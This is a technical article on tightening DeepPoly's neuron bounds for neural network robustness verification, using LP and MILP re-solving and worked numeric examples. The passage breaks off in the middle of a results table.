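# Refining DeepPoly bounds with linear programming, mixed-integer programming and spurious-region guidance

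## How DeepPoly bounds a network and where it loses precision

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given set. DeepPoly is one of the standard methods. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, and Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, still count it among the lightweight methods that verifiers run before slower ones. DeepPoly computes a lower and an upper bound on the values each neuron can take, and is fast enough to handle networks with 88,500 hidden neurons. However, its bounds are often too loose to prove properties that in fact hold. Much work since 2019 has tried to recover the lost precision, and all of it starts from the same few places where DeepPoly loses it.

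### Local robustness as a set of inequalities

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image, and returns one score per label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function, here always the ReLU, max(0, x). The value before the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, and the value after it is the post-activation.

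Tiny changes to an input can flip the answer, which is why the property that verifiers most often target is local robustness: every input within a radius ε of a given input receives the same label. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box in which each pixel ranges over its own small interval. If c is the right label, local robustness amounts to one inequality for every other label t:

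score of c − score of t > 0, for every input in the box.

A network with ten labels therefore needs nine such inequalities. Testing inputs one by one cannot prove them, because a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and even two possible values per pixel would give 2^784 images. Computing the exact minimum of each difference is possible in principle but NP-complete. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that on a network of 300 neurons, the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest change to one input that changes its label.

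Bounds avoid this problem because a positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove robustness. If the lower bound is negative, the true minimum could still be on either side of zero. Zhong, Ta and Khoo, in *ARENA*, give a three-label network for which DeepPoly's lower bound on both score differences is −0.2, so these bounds alone cannot show whether the network is robust.

DeepPoly is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, but it is not complete, meaning there are properties it cannot decide however long it runs. Singh and colleagues prove each of its rules sound and extend the guarantee to floating-point arithmetic by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), even optimal relaxations that treat all neurons of a layer together remain incomplete for general ReLU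 networks.

### What DeepPoly stores for each neuron

DeepPoly treats the pre-activation and the post-activation as separate variables. For each, it keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier variables, along with two concrete bounds, the numbers l and u. For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so this step loses no precision.

For a ReLU y = max(0, x), everything depends on the concrete bounds of x. If l ≥ 0, then y = x throughout; if u ≤ 0, then y = 0 throughout. In either case the neuron is stable and DeepPoly represents it exactly. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable. Its graph over [l, u] has a kink at zero, and no single linear expression matches it. The smallest convex region around that graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three constraints describe it:

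y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower lines, whichever leaves the smaller area. The area is ½·u·(u − l) with y ≥ 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) with y ≥ x, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. When it uses y ≥ x, it records l as the concrete lower bound of y, although a ReLU's output is never negative, because its rules require the concrete bounds to cover everything that the linear bounds allow.

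DeepPoly drops one of the two valid lower lines for each ReLU because it computes l and u by back-substitution. To find a lower bound for a weighted sum, it replaces every variable that has a positive coefficient with its linear lower bound, and every variable that has a negative coefficient with its linear upper bound. This gives an expression over earlier variables. DeepPoly repeats the step layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression smallest. The upper bound works the same way with the roles exchanged. If DeepPoly kept both lower lines, a sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p possible lower bounds after a single step. With one line, it only ever carries one expression.

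For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, back-substitution for one neuron takes on the order of n²·L operations. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so the work runs in parallel. On a six-layer MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with three earlier tools (AI², Fast-Lin and DeepZ) at six radii between 0.005 and 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest of the four and proved robustness in the most cases.

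### Example A

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, illustrate the trouble with a network small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two ReLUs:

x3 = x1 − x2 and y1 = ReLU(x3)

x4 = x1 + x2 + 2.5 and y2 = ReLU(x4)

The property is y2 − y1 > 0. DeepPoly's pass over the network produces these items:

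| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | −2 | 2 |
| x4 | x1 + x2 + 2.5 | x1 + x2 + 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| y1 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| y2 | x4 | x4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The neuron that outputs y2 is stable because its input x4 is always at least 0.5. The neuron that outputs y1 is unstable. Its input bounds satisfy u = −l, so the two candidate lower lines give relaxations of equal area, and DeepPoly uses y1 ≥ 0.

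Now the property. In y2 − y1 the variable y2 has a positive coefficient and y1 a negative one, so back-substitution uses the lower bound of y2 and the upper bound of y1:

y2 − y1 ≥ x4 − (0.5·x3 + 1)

= (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 1

= 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

Over the box, this expression is smallest at x1 = x2 = −1, where it equals −0.5. This bound is tighter than the −1.5 from subtracting the concrete bounds (0.5 − 2), but it is still negative, so DeepPoly does not prove the property.

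The property nevertheless holds. Where x1 ≥ x2, the first ReLU is active and the difference is 2·x2 + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. Everywhere else y1 = 0 and the difference is x1 + x2 + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so DeepPoly's bound of −0.5 is too low by 1. That bound came from the corner x1 = x2 = −1, where the pre-activation x3 is 0. The network computes y1 = 0 there, but the upper line 0.5·x3 + 1 allows y1 to be 1.

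### Where the slack comes from

Yang and colleagues point out that all loss of precision in a ReLU network starts at unstable neurons. The loss arises at these neurons in different ways, so the remedies differ too.

The easiest loss to see comes from DeepPoly keeping only one lower line for each unstable neuron. Take an unstable neuron with input x in [−2, 2] and output y, and suppose a later layer computes y − 0.5·x, which is possible if a stable neuron passes x along. The true value is |x|/2, which is never below 0. With y ≥ 0, DeepPoly obtains −0.5·x, whose minimum is −1. With y ≥ x, it obtains 0.5·x, whose minimum is also −1. A linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can use both lines at once and returns 0. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, the linear program works with the intersection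 of DeepPoly's two choices, which makes it more accurate and slower. Any line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes, and α = 0.5 would have given 0 here with a single line. DeepPoly considers only α = 0 and α = 1, and it chooses between them by the area of the relaxation, without regard to the expression it will later have to bound.

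In Example A, the missing line does not affect the result. The calculation uses only the upper bound of y1, so a linear program with the full triangle also gives −0.5.

The remaining loss comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. Singh and colleagues' running example contains the sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), again with inputs in [−1, 1]. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the two upper lines add up to x1 + 2, and DeepPoly concludes that the sum is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for instance, each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. The absolute values of the two pre-activations never sum to more than 2, so both cannot be large at once, but two separate triangles do not capture this constraint. Adding the second lower line does not improve the bound here either. The best bound obtainable with a separate triangle at every neuron is called the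 single-neuron barrier, and here it is 3.

Example A loses precision because the triangle depends on x3 only through the interval [−2, 2], and not on which inputs produce each value of x3. Ignoring a neighbouring neuron cannot be the cause, since only one neuron is unstable. The inequality y1 ≤ x1 + 1, which uses the input x1 directly, holds on the whole box because x1 − x2 ≤ x1 + 1 and 0 ≤ x1 + 1. Adding it gives y2 − y1 ≥ x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.5, and 0.5 is the exact minimum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this sort, which cover the ReLU together with the weighted sum in front of it. They get past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time.

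Salman and colleagues computed upper bounds on the share of MNIST test images that some perturbation could make a network misclassify. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against attacks, at ε = 0.1, a greedy method that keeps one lower line per ReLU, as DeepPoly does, gave a bound of 71.34%. Linear programs with the full triangle at every neuron lowered it to 61.59%, and an exact solver with an hour per problem lowered it to 34.37%. Restoring the second lower line and recomputing all the intermediate bounds with it thus recovered about ten percentage points, while at least 27 more could not be recovered with the triangle relaxation.

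Finally, precision losses compound across layers. The upper line of an unstable neuron depends on its l and u, so a loose bound in an early layer makes a larger triangle in the next, which loosens later bounds further. A loose bound can also make DeepPoly relax a neuron that is actually stable. Suppose the next layer subtracts 2.5 from the sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) above. The true range is [−2.5, −0.5], so the neuron is always off and needs no relaxation, but DeepPoly computes [−2.5, 0.5] and treats it as unstable. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues computed the bounds of layer 2 both with plain linear programs and with a more accurate method. The more accurate layer 2 bounds gave clearly tighter bounds in layer 3.

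### What tighter bounds buy

The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is ½·(−l)·u. Narrowing the interval from either side shrinks the triangle, which vanishes when l or u reaches 0 and the neuron becomes stable. The following table applies this to the unstable neuron of Example A. The last column is the bound on y2 − y1 that DeepPoly would obtain if x3 were confined to the interval in the first column.

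| Bounds on x3 | Upper line at x3 = 0 | Triangle area | Area with one lower line | Bound on y2 − y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| [−2, 1] | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.17 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| [−2, 0.5] | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.1 |
| [−2, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The bound improves by the same amount that the upper line drops at x3 = 0, where the line is furthest above the ReLU. The triangle's area is only a rough guide to the bound. The intervals [−1, 1] and [−2, 0.5] give triangles of equal area, but only [−2, 0.5] yields a proof. The proof can succeed while the neuron is still unstable.

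There are two ways to get these tighter bounds. The first is to solve a linear or mixed-integer program for the neuron to try to find a smaller interval that still holds for all inputs in the box. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) brought this combination of linear and mixed-integer programming to robustness certification. In Example A, x3 equals 2 at (1, −1) and −2 at (−1, 1), so no smaller interval exists for it. With this approach, an integer program would instead have to treat the ReLU exactly when it bounds y2 − y1.

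The other way is to bound x3 only over the inputs that would violate the property, those with y2 − y1 ≤ 0. This is enough because a robustness proof only has to rule out those inputs. Yang and colleagues add the negated property to DeepPoly's constraints and tighten the neurons' bounds under that assumption. For Example A, this narrows the interval of x3 enough for a second DeepPoly pass to prove the property.

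## Re-solving a neuron's bounds with a linear program

DeepPoly keeps only two of the triangle's three sides at every unstable ReLU. A linear program (LP) includes all three as constraints, and a solver finds the smallest value a neuron can take under these constraints. This is slower than back-substitution, but given the same intervals for the earlier neurons, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can return a tighter bound.

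### The program for one neuron

Let z be the pre-activation of a neuron in layer k. The LP has one variable for each input and two for every neuron in layers 1 to k − 1, its pre-activation x and its post-activation y. It minimises

z = w1·y1 + … + wn·yn + b,

where y1 to yn are the post-activations of layer k − 1, under these constraints:

- Each input lies within ε of its original value.
- Each pre-activation in layers 1 to k − 1 equals its weighted sum.
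- Each ReLU in those layers satisfies y = x if l ≥ 0, y = 0 if u ≤ 0, and y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) if l < 0 < u.

The minimum becomes the neuron's new l. Maximising the same expression gives u, so each neuron needs two LPs. Both bounds are sound because every real run of the network satisfies all the constraints, so the LP searches a region that contains every value z can take. To check robustness, the solver minimises the score of c minus the score of t, with one LP for each wrong label t.

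The triangle constraints need fixed values of l and u before the solver starts, so the LPs are solved layer by layer. Layer 1 needs no LP because its neurons are weighted sums of inputs from a box, which interval arithmetic bounds exactly. The LPs for layer 2 use triangles built from those exact intervals. Their results give narrower intervals for layer 2, which give smaller triangles in the LPs for layer 3, and so on. The LPs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel. Integer programming solvers have long used the same procedure, called optimisation-based bound tightening, for preprocessing.

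### Example B: a neuron that becomes stable

The inputs x1 and x2 again range over [−1, 1]. The network computes

a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2)

z = a − 0.5·b + 1

and then applies a ReLU to z. The neuron that outputs b is stable, because its input is never below 0. Writing s for x1 + x2, which ranges over [−2, 2], this makes z = a − 0.5·s. That equals |s|/2, so the true range of z is [0, 1].

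a − 0.5·s has the same form as the earlier y − 0.5·x, so DeepPoly's lower bound is −1 whichever lower line it uses, and its interval is [−1, 1]. The LP includes both lines as constraints. Adding half of a ≥ 0 to half of a ≥ s gives a ≥ 0.5·s, so z ≥ 0 and the LP returns [0, 1]. The ReLU on z is now stable and needs no relaxation.

To see what this does further on, let w = ReLU(z) and v = ReLU(z + 1). The second of these is stable even under DeepPoly's bounds, since z + 1 is at least 0. Suppose the next layer computes d = w − v + 1, which is always exactly 0. The upper bound on d depends on the interval for z:

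| Method used to bound d | Interval for z | Upper bound on d |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| LP | [−1, 1] | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly | [0, 1] | 0 |
| LP | [0, 1] | 0 |

With the old interval, the triangle for w still allows w = 0.5 at z = 0, and even an LP over the whole network cannot remove that point. Plain DeepPoly is exact with the new interval. Solving two LPs for z helped more here than solving one for d, which is the basic reason for refining hidden neurons.

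The gain comes entirely from the second lower line. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that back-substitution returns the optimum of an LP that contains only the same single lower and upper line per neuron, provided that every computation uses the same lines for a given neuron and certain other conditions hold. In Example B, an LP that contains a ≥ 0 but not a ≥ s returns −1, the same bound as DeepPoly.

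### Why Example A stays at −0.5

On Example A, whose property is y2 − y1 > 0, the LP gives the same lower bound as DeepPoly, −0.5. This is because DeepPoly's bound is attained at x1 = x2 = −1 with y1 = 1, and that point also satisfies the full triangle's constraints.

The two examples differ in the sign of one coefficient. In Example B, a has a positive coefficient in z, so minimising z makes a as small as its lower lines allow. The LP has two lower lines for a, while DeepPoly has one. In Example A, y1 has a negative coefficient, so minimising makes y1 as large as its upper line allows, and both methods have the same upper line. When a bound depends only on upper lines, the LP can improve it only by narrowing intervals in earlier layers. The interval [−2, 2] for x3 is already exact, so it cannot be narrowed.

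### The single-neuron barrier

This limit also applies to methods other than LPs. Salman and colleagues describe a family of methods that enclose each non-linear function between a convex lower function and a concave upper one. The family includes DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. The tightest such enclosure of a ReLU is the triangle, so the layer-by-layer LP gives the tightest bounds in the family.

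The same limit applies to methods that start from the dual problem. A dual method replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and the method searches for the highest one. Salman and colleagues prove that, for the triangle relaxation, the best multipliers give exactly the LP's optimum. They also prove that the best bound is the same when the penalties apply to the true equation y = max(0, x), without any relaxation. The result extends to sigmoid, tanh and several other functions. It does not cover constraints that tie several neurons together, which later methods use to get past the limit.

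To measure how far the barrier lies from the truth, Salman and colleagues compared three algorithms on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The fastest uses one lower line per ReLU throughout. The intermediate one bounds the hidden neurons that way and solves LPs only for the final score differences. The most accurate solves two LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then solves the final LPs. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

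They trained the networks normally, on adversarial examples, or with a method built on the LP relaxation itself. The table shows more of their MNIST results, converted to the share of test images that each method proves both correctly classified and robust. The network again has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the exact solver again had an hour per problem. The last column gives the share of images for which that solver found no misclassified perturbation, which no sound method could exceed.

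| Training | ε | One lower line | LP at every neuron | Exact solver | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| LP-based | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| LP-based | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

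The LP verifies more images, about ten percentage points more in the middle rows. For the networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, though, most of what the exact solver adds lies beyond the barrier. In the last row, the LP recovers nearly everything the exact solver adds, because training shaped the network so that the triangle relaxation loses little. How much an LP can gain therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

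A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness, for ten images per dataset, and compared it with the smallest label-changing perturbation found by an attack algorithm. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the provable radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These factors somewhat overstate how loose the provable radii are, since the true radius lies between the two and the attack may miss the smallest perturbation. Replacing the single lower line with LPs at every neuron closed little of the gap.

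Plain LPs also give loose bounds for hidden neurons. For one MNIST image and a network with five layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues used them to bound the neurons of layer 3 in 2.6 seconds, and the intervals were 1.76 wide on average. Treating up to 116 earlier ReLUs exactly reduced the average width to 0.90 but took 3,300 seconds.

### Reaching the LP bound without an LP solver

The main objection to using LPs is that much less computation can give the same bound. The answer in Example B came from adding half of a ≥ 0 to half of a ≥ s, which gives a single line, a ≥ 0.5·s. Back-substitution with that line gives z ≥ 0 without a solver.

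In general, when an LP minimises an expression in which a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, its optimum rests on some mixture of the two lower bounds y ≥ x and y ≥ 0. Weighting them by α and 1 − α gives y ≥ αx. So for some choice of slopes α, one per unstable neuron, back-substitution gives exactly the LP's value. The α-CROWN method searches for those slopes by gradient steps. In each step, it runs back-substitution, computes how the resulting bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clips them to [0, 1]. Each step takes one full backward pass, which consists of matrix multiplications that run well on a GPU. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no gradient steps and every slope at 0 or 1. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural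 Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) describes CROWN, the bound propagation method without the α, as numerically identical to DeepPoly.

In Example B, the bound on z is −2·|α − 0.5|, where α is the slope. Starting from DeepPoly's α = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the slope moves to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and back to 0.4, while the bound rises from −1 to −0.6 and then stays at −0.2. Smaller steps would bring it to 0. Each of these values is a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, but stopping at −0.2 leaves the next ReLU unstable, where the LP would have made it stable.

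Slope optimisation matches the LP only if the search converges and the triangles come from the same intervals l and u as in the LP. Each bound also needs its own slopes, because the best slope depends on the expression. For a − 0.2·s, the best choice is α = 0.2, and α = 0.5 gives −0.6 instead of 0. Matching the layer-by-layer LP therefore requires separate searches for the lower and upper bounds of every unstable neuron. The intervals must also be no tighter than the earlier constraints imply. If an integer program has proved a tighter l for some neuron, the LP can add x ≥ l as a constraint, but the slopes alone cannot express it.

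In practice, verifiers rarely do all of this work. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the final layer. Their method tightens the hidden neurons' bounds with little computation whenever new linear constraints become available.

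Zhao and colleagues found that slope optimisation reduced the average width of hidden neurons' pre-activation intervals from 96.2 with CROWN to 53.5 on 85 MNIST problems from the annual neural network verification competition. The average number of unstable neurons fell proportionally less, from 302 to 269. An exact solver then took over with these bounds and a 20-minute limit, and settled 61 problems, compared with 62 using the plain CROWN bounds. The much narrower intervals had not made the remaining problems easier to decide. Zhao and colleagues also point out that α-CROWN can match the single-neuron barrier but cannot cross it.

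### What a solver still adds

An LP solver can prove that a set of constraints has no solution. Adding z ≤ −0.1 to Example B makes the program infeasible, which proves that no input produces such a z. Similarly, a property holds if adding its negation to the constraints makes them infeasible. Methods that rule out spurious regions rely on these infeasibility proofs.

A solver also accepts further linear constraints without a change to the algorithm. These include y1 ≤ x1 + 1, which makes the bound in Example A exact, and constraints that link several ReLUs. The solver returns the point at which it found the minimum, and that point shows which ReLUs caused the slack. In Example A, the point has y1 = 1 where the network computes 0.

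Bound propagation has been catching up on the first two of these. It can handle an extra constraint by giving it a multiplier, as in the dual problem. Suppose we want to minimise x1 over the box [−1, 1]² subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 1. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum of x1 + β·(1 − x1 − x2) over the box is a valid lower bound. This minimum is −|1 − β|, so β = 1 gives the exact answer, 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best multiplier for one constraint over a box is always at one of a few breakpoints, so sorting them finds it exactly. With several constraints, they optimise one multiplier at a time, which no longer guarantees the exact optimum. They also detect infeasibility directly. If an expression must be at most 0 but its smallest value over the box is positive, no input satisfies the constraint.

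They compared this method with solvers on one hard problem from ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It took 0.0028 seconds per round with an average error of 0.00085. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with an average error of 0.0007. Gurobi still took 2.08 seconds with a single iteration, because it spent most of the time setting up each problem. PDLP, a Google solver that uses only matrix-vector products and can run on a GPU, returned no valid bound in 38% of calls when stopped after 20 iterations.

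The comparison is not conclusive for the LPs in this section. The LPs in the comparison have only the network's inputs as variables, since bound propagation has already replaced every hidden neuron by a linear bound, and ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. The LP for a deep neuron in an image classifier has thousands of variables and can still mix the lines of every ReLU.

### What the programs cost

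In an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, each LP for layer 2 has 1,184 variables (784 inputs, 200 pre-activations and 200 post-activations), while each LP for layer 9 has 3,984, linked by about 437,000 weights. A complete pass takes up to 3,200 LPs per image, two for each of the 1,600 neurons in layers 2 to 9. Neurons that DeepPoly has already found stable need none. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) also counts two programs per neuron, and describes the approach as scaling badly to deep and large networks. *DCEmbed* (2026) notes that preprocessing time can be substantial even with a limit of 0.1 seconds per solve.

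The LPs for one layer, however, have the same constraints and differ only in their objective. A simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner of the allowed region, can therefore start each LP from the previous one's solution. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) ran Gurobi this way when comparing it with dual methods designed for GPUs.

Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, instead use the similarity to solve the LPs together on a GPU. They stack the LPs as columns of one matrix, so each iteration consists mainly of two products with the shared constraint matrix. On one test problem, such a product took the same time for 512 columns as for 32. They tested the method on 20 neural network verification problems with about 1,000 to 1,900 variables each, minimising and maximising every variable. Gurobi,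 solving the LPs one after another on a CPU, took 379.7 seconds per problem on average. The GPU took 14.8 seconds, about what 26 CPU cores would achieve if the work divided perfectly.

Approximate solutions can be unsound, because a bound that is slightly too tight could certify a false property. Blin and colleagues therefore require a highly accurate dual solution, widen each computed bound by a safety margin, and accept only improvements larger than 0.0001. Between 2% and 25% of the LPs in each problem had not converged after 100,000 iterations. The LPs narrowed the interval of only about one variable in twelve, though Gurobi's preprocessing had already tightened the problems.

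Tighter bounds are useful only if they help decide more problems, and the evidence for that is mixed. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) used LPs to tighten bounds from interval arithmetic, which are looser than DeepPoly's, on 1,080 trained networks. This made exact optimisation over the networks significantly faster but hardly increased the number of problems solved within the time limit.

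Other recent work still uses LPs but makes them smaller or solves fewer of them. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, first enclose a layer's possible outputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides. Each LP for the next layer ranges over that polytope alone, so its size does not grow with depth. The polytope must capture more than a separate interval for each neuron. In Example B, the intervals a ∈ [0, 2] and b ∈ [0, 4] give only z ≥ −1. Adding the constraint a − b ≥ −2, which holds for every input, gives z ≥ 0 and makes the next ReLU stable. Constructing the polytope takes more computation, because Khalife and colleagues solve a semidefinite program, a harder kind of problem than an LP, for each side.

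*Fit-LRP* (2026) uses exact optimisation only for the final bound and can take the hidden neurons' bounds from existing methods. On the hardest instances of safety properties for controllers of physical systems, its CPU-based approach can outperform GPU-based branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. It does not yet support GPUs. According to *Fit-LRP*, the main obstacle to handling larger systems is combining GPU computation of the hidden bounds with CPU computation of the final one.

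## Exact bounds from mixed-integer programs under a time limit

An LP cannot get past the single-neuron barrier because the triangle contains points that no ReLU produces, such as the one where the LP reaches −0.5 in Example A. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, which is enough to exclude those points. Its bounds are exact if the solver finishes, but often it does not.

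### One binary variable per ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the encoding that later verifiers build on. For each unstable ReLU y = max(0, x) with l < 0 < u, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes 0 ≤ x − l, which always holds. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y = x. The first then requires x ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which always holds. Together, the two cases give exactly the graph of the ReLU. At x = 0 both values of a are possible, and both give y = 0.

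Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. The output y can be as large as the smaller of u·a and x − l(1 − a). The first of these grows with a and the second shrinks, since l is negative, so the best choice of a makes them equal. That happens at a = (x − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper line of the triangle, and the other two constraints are its lower lines. The LP of the previous section is therefore this MILP without the requirement that a be an integer.

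### Example A solved exactly

In Example A the property is y2 − y1 > 0. The only unstable ReLU is y1 = ReLU(x3), where x3 = x1 − x2 lies in [−2, 2]. The MILP minimises y2 − y1 over the box, subject to y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x3, y1 ≤ 2a and y1 ≤ x3 + 2(1 − a), where a is binary.

| Value of a | What the constraints imply | Minimum of y2 − y1 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in [0, 1] | the triangle relaxation | −0.5 | x1 = x2 = −1, with a = 0.5 and y1 = 1 |
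| 0 | x1 ≤ x2 and y1 = 0 | 0.5 | x1 = x2 = −1 |
| 1 | x1 ≥ x2 and y1 = x1 − x2 | 0.5 | x2 = −1, any x1 |

With a binary variable, the minimum is 0.5, which proves the property. The same program can bound a hidden neuron, with the neuron's pre-activation as the objective.

### Why tight bounds make the program easier

The bounds l and u appear as coefficients in the encoding, so they must be computed before the MILP starts. Any sound values give the same exact answer, but looser values give a looser relaxation. If Example A used −10 and 10 for x3 instead of −2 and 2, the minimum with a binary variable would still be 0.5, but the relaxed minimum would drop from −0.5 to −4.5. Solvers work by solving relaxations, so looser bounds make them do more work. Tight bounds also show that some neurons are stable, and a stable neuron needs no binary variable.

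Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. The search for the final answer examined 1,279 cases on average instead of about 2, but most of the extra time, 4,465 seconds, went into computing the hidden neurons' bounds, presumably because those programs use the same looser constraints.

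Computing tight bounds also takes time, so the verifier tightens them only where that can help. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves an LP only for neurons that are still unstable. It stops as soon as one bound determines the neuron's sign, because tightening the other bound would not change the encoding. Solving LPs for every neuron from the start roughly doubled the total time, to 7.8 seconds.

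### What a solver has proved when time runs out

A MILP solver first solves the LP relaxation, in which each binary variable can take any value in [0, 1]. If a binary variable is fractional in the solution, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. The original problem and its subproblems form a tree, with one LP at each node.

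When minimising, the solver tracks two numbers. The best solution found is the smallest objective value so far at a point that satisfies all the constraints. The proven bound is the smaller of that value and the lowest LP value among the parts of the tree that are still open. The true minimum is at least the proven bound and at most the best solution found. The solver discards any part of the tree whose LP value is at least the best solution found, and it finishes when the two numbers are equal.

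On Example A the search could run as follows.

| Stage | Best solution found | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation solved, network evaluated at x1 = x2 = −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Case a = 0 solved | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Case a = 1 solved | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the time limit stops the solver at either of the first two stages, the only lower bound it has proved is −0.5. The value 0.5 is the true minimum, but the solver has not yet ruled out a smaller value in the case a = 1. If it had first evaluated the network at x1 = x2 = 0, its best solution would have been 2.5, and using that as a lower bound would have been wrong. The mistake would be harder to notice at a hidden neuron, where an l that is too high can make an unstable neuron look stable. Every later bound would then rest on a false assumption.

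The best solution found is still useful in the final program. If its objective value is negative, its inputs are a candidate counterexample, which one run of the network can confirm.

If the solver times out, its bound is sound but not exact. Once the solver has finished the first relaxation, the bound is also at least as tight as the LP bound with the same l and u. Zhao and colleagues save further time by stopping the solver on a hidden neuron once the proven bound determines the neuron's sign. In the final program, they have the solver discard every case whose bound is already above 0, since verification does not need the exact minimum.

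Because the solver runs under a time limit, results vary with processor speed. ETH Zurich warns of this in the documentation for ERAN, its verifier that includes DeepPoly and several of its refinements. An exact method can also time out on inputs that an inexact one can verify. With 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues could only establish that between 14.4% and 30.8% of test images could be misclassified by one MNIST network with 500 ReLUs. Their MILP solver timed out on 372 images that an earlier method, based on a semidefinite relaxation, had proved robust.

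### Why the cost rises

A program with K binary variables has 2^K combinations of values, and in the worst case the solver needs an LP for each. In practice it discards most of them early. The convolutional network above had 121 unstable ReLUs per image on average, which allows more than 10^36 combinations, yet the solver usually needed a handful of LPs or fewer for the final program. Results for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 show that the total number of ReLUs says little about the time:

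| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong labels ruled out in advance | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
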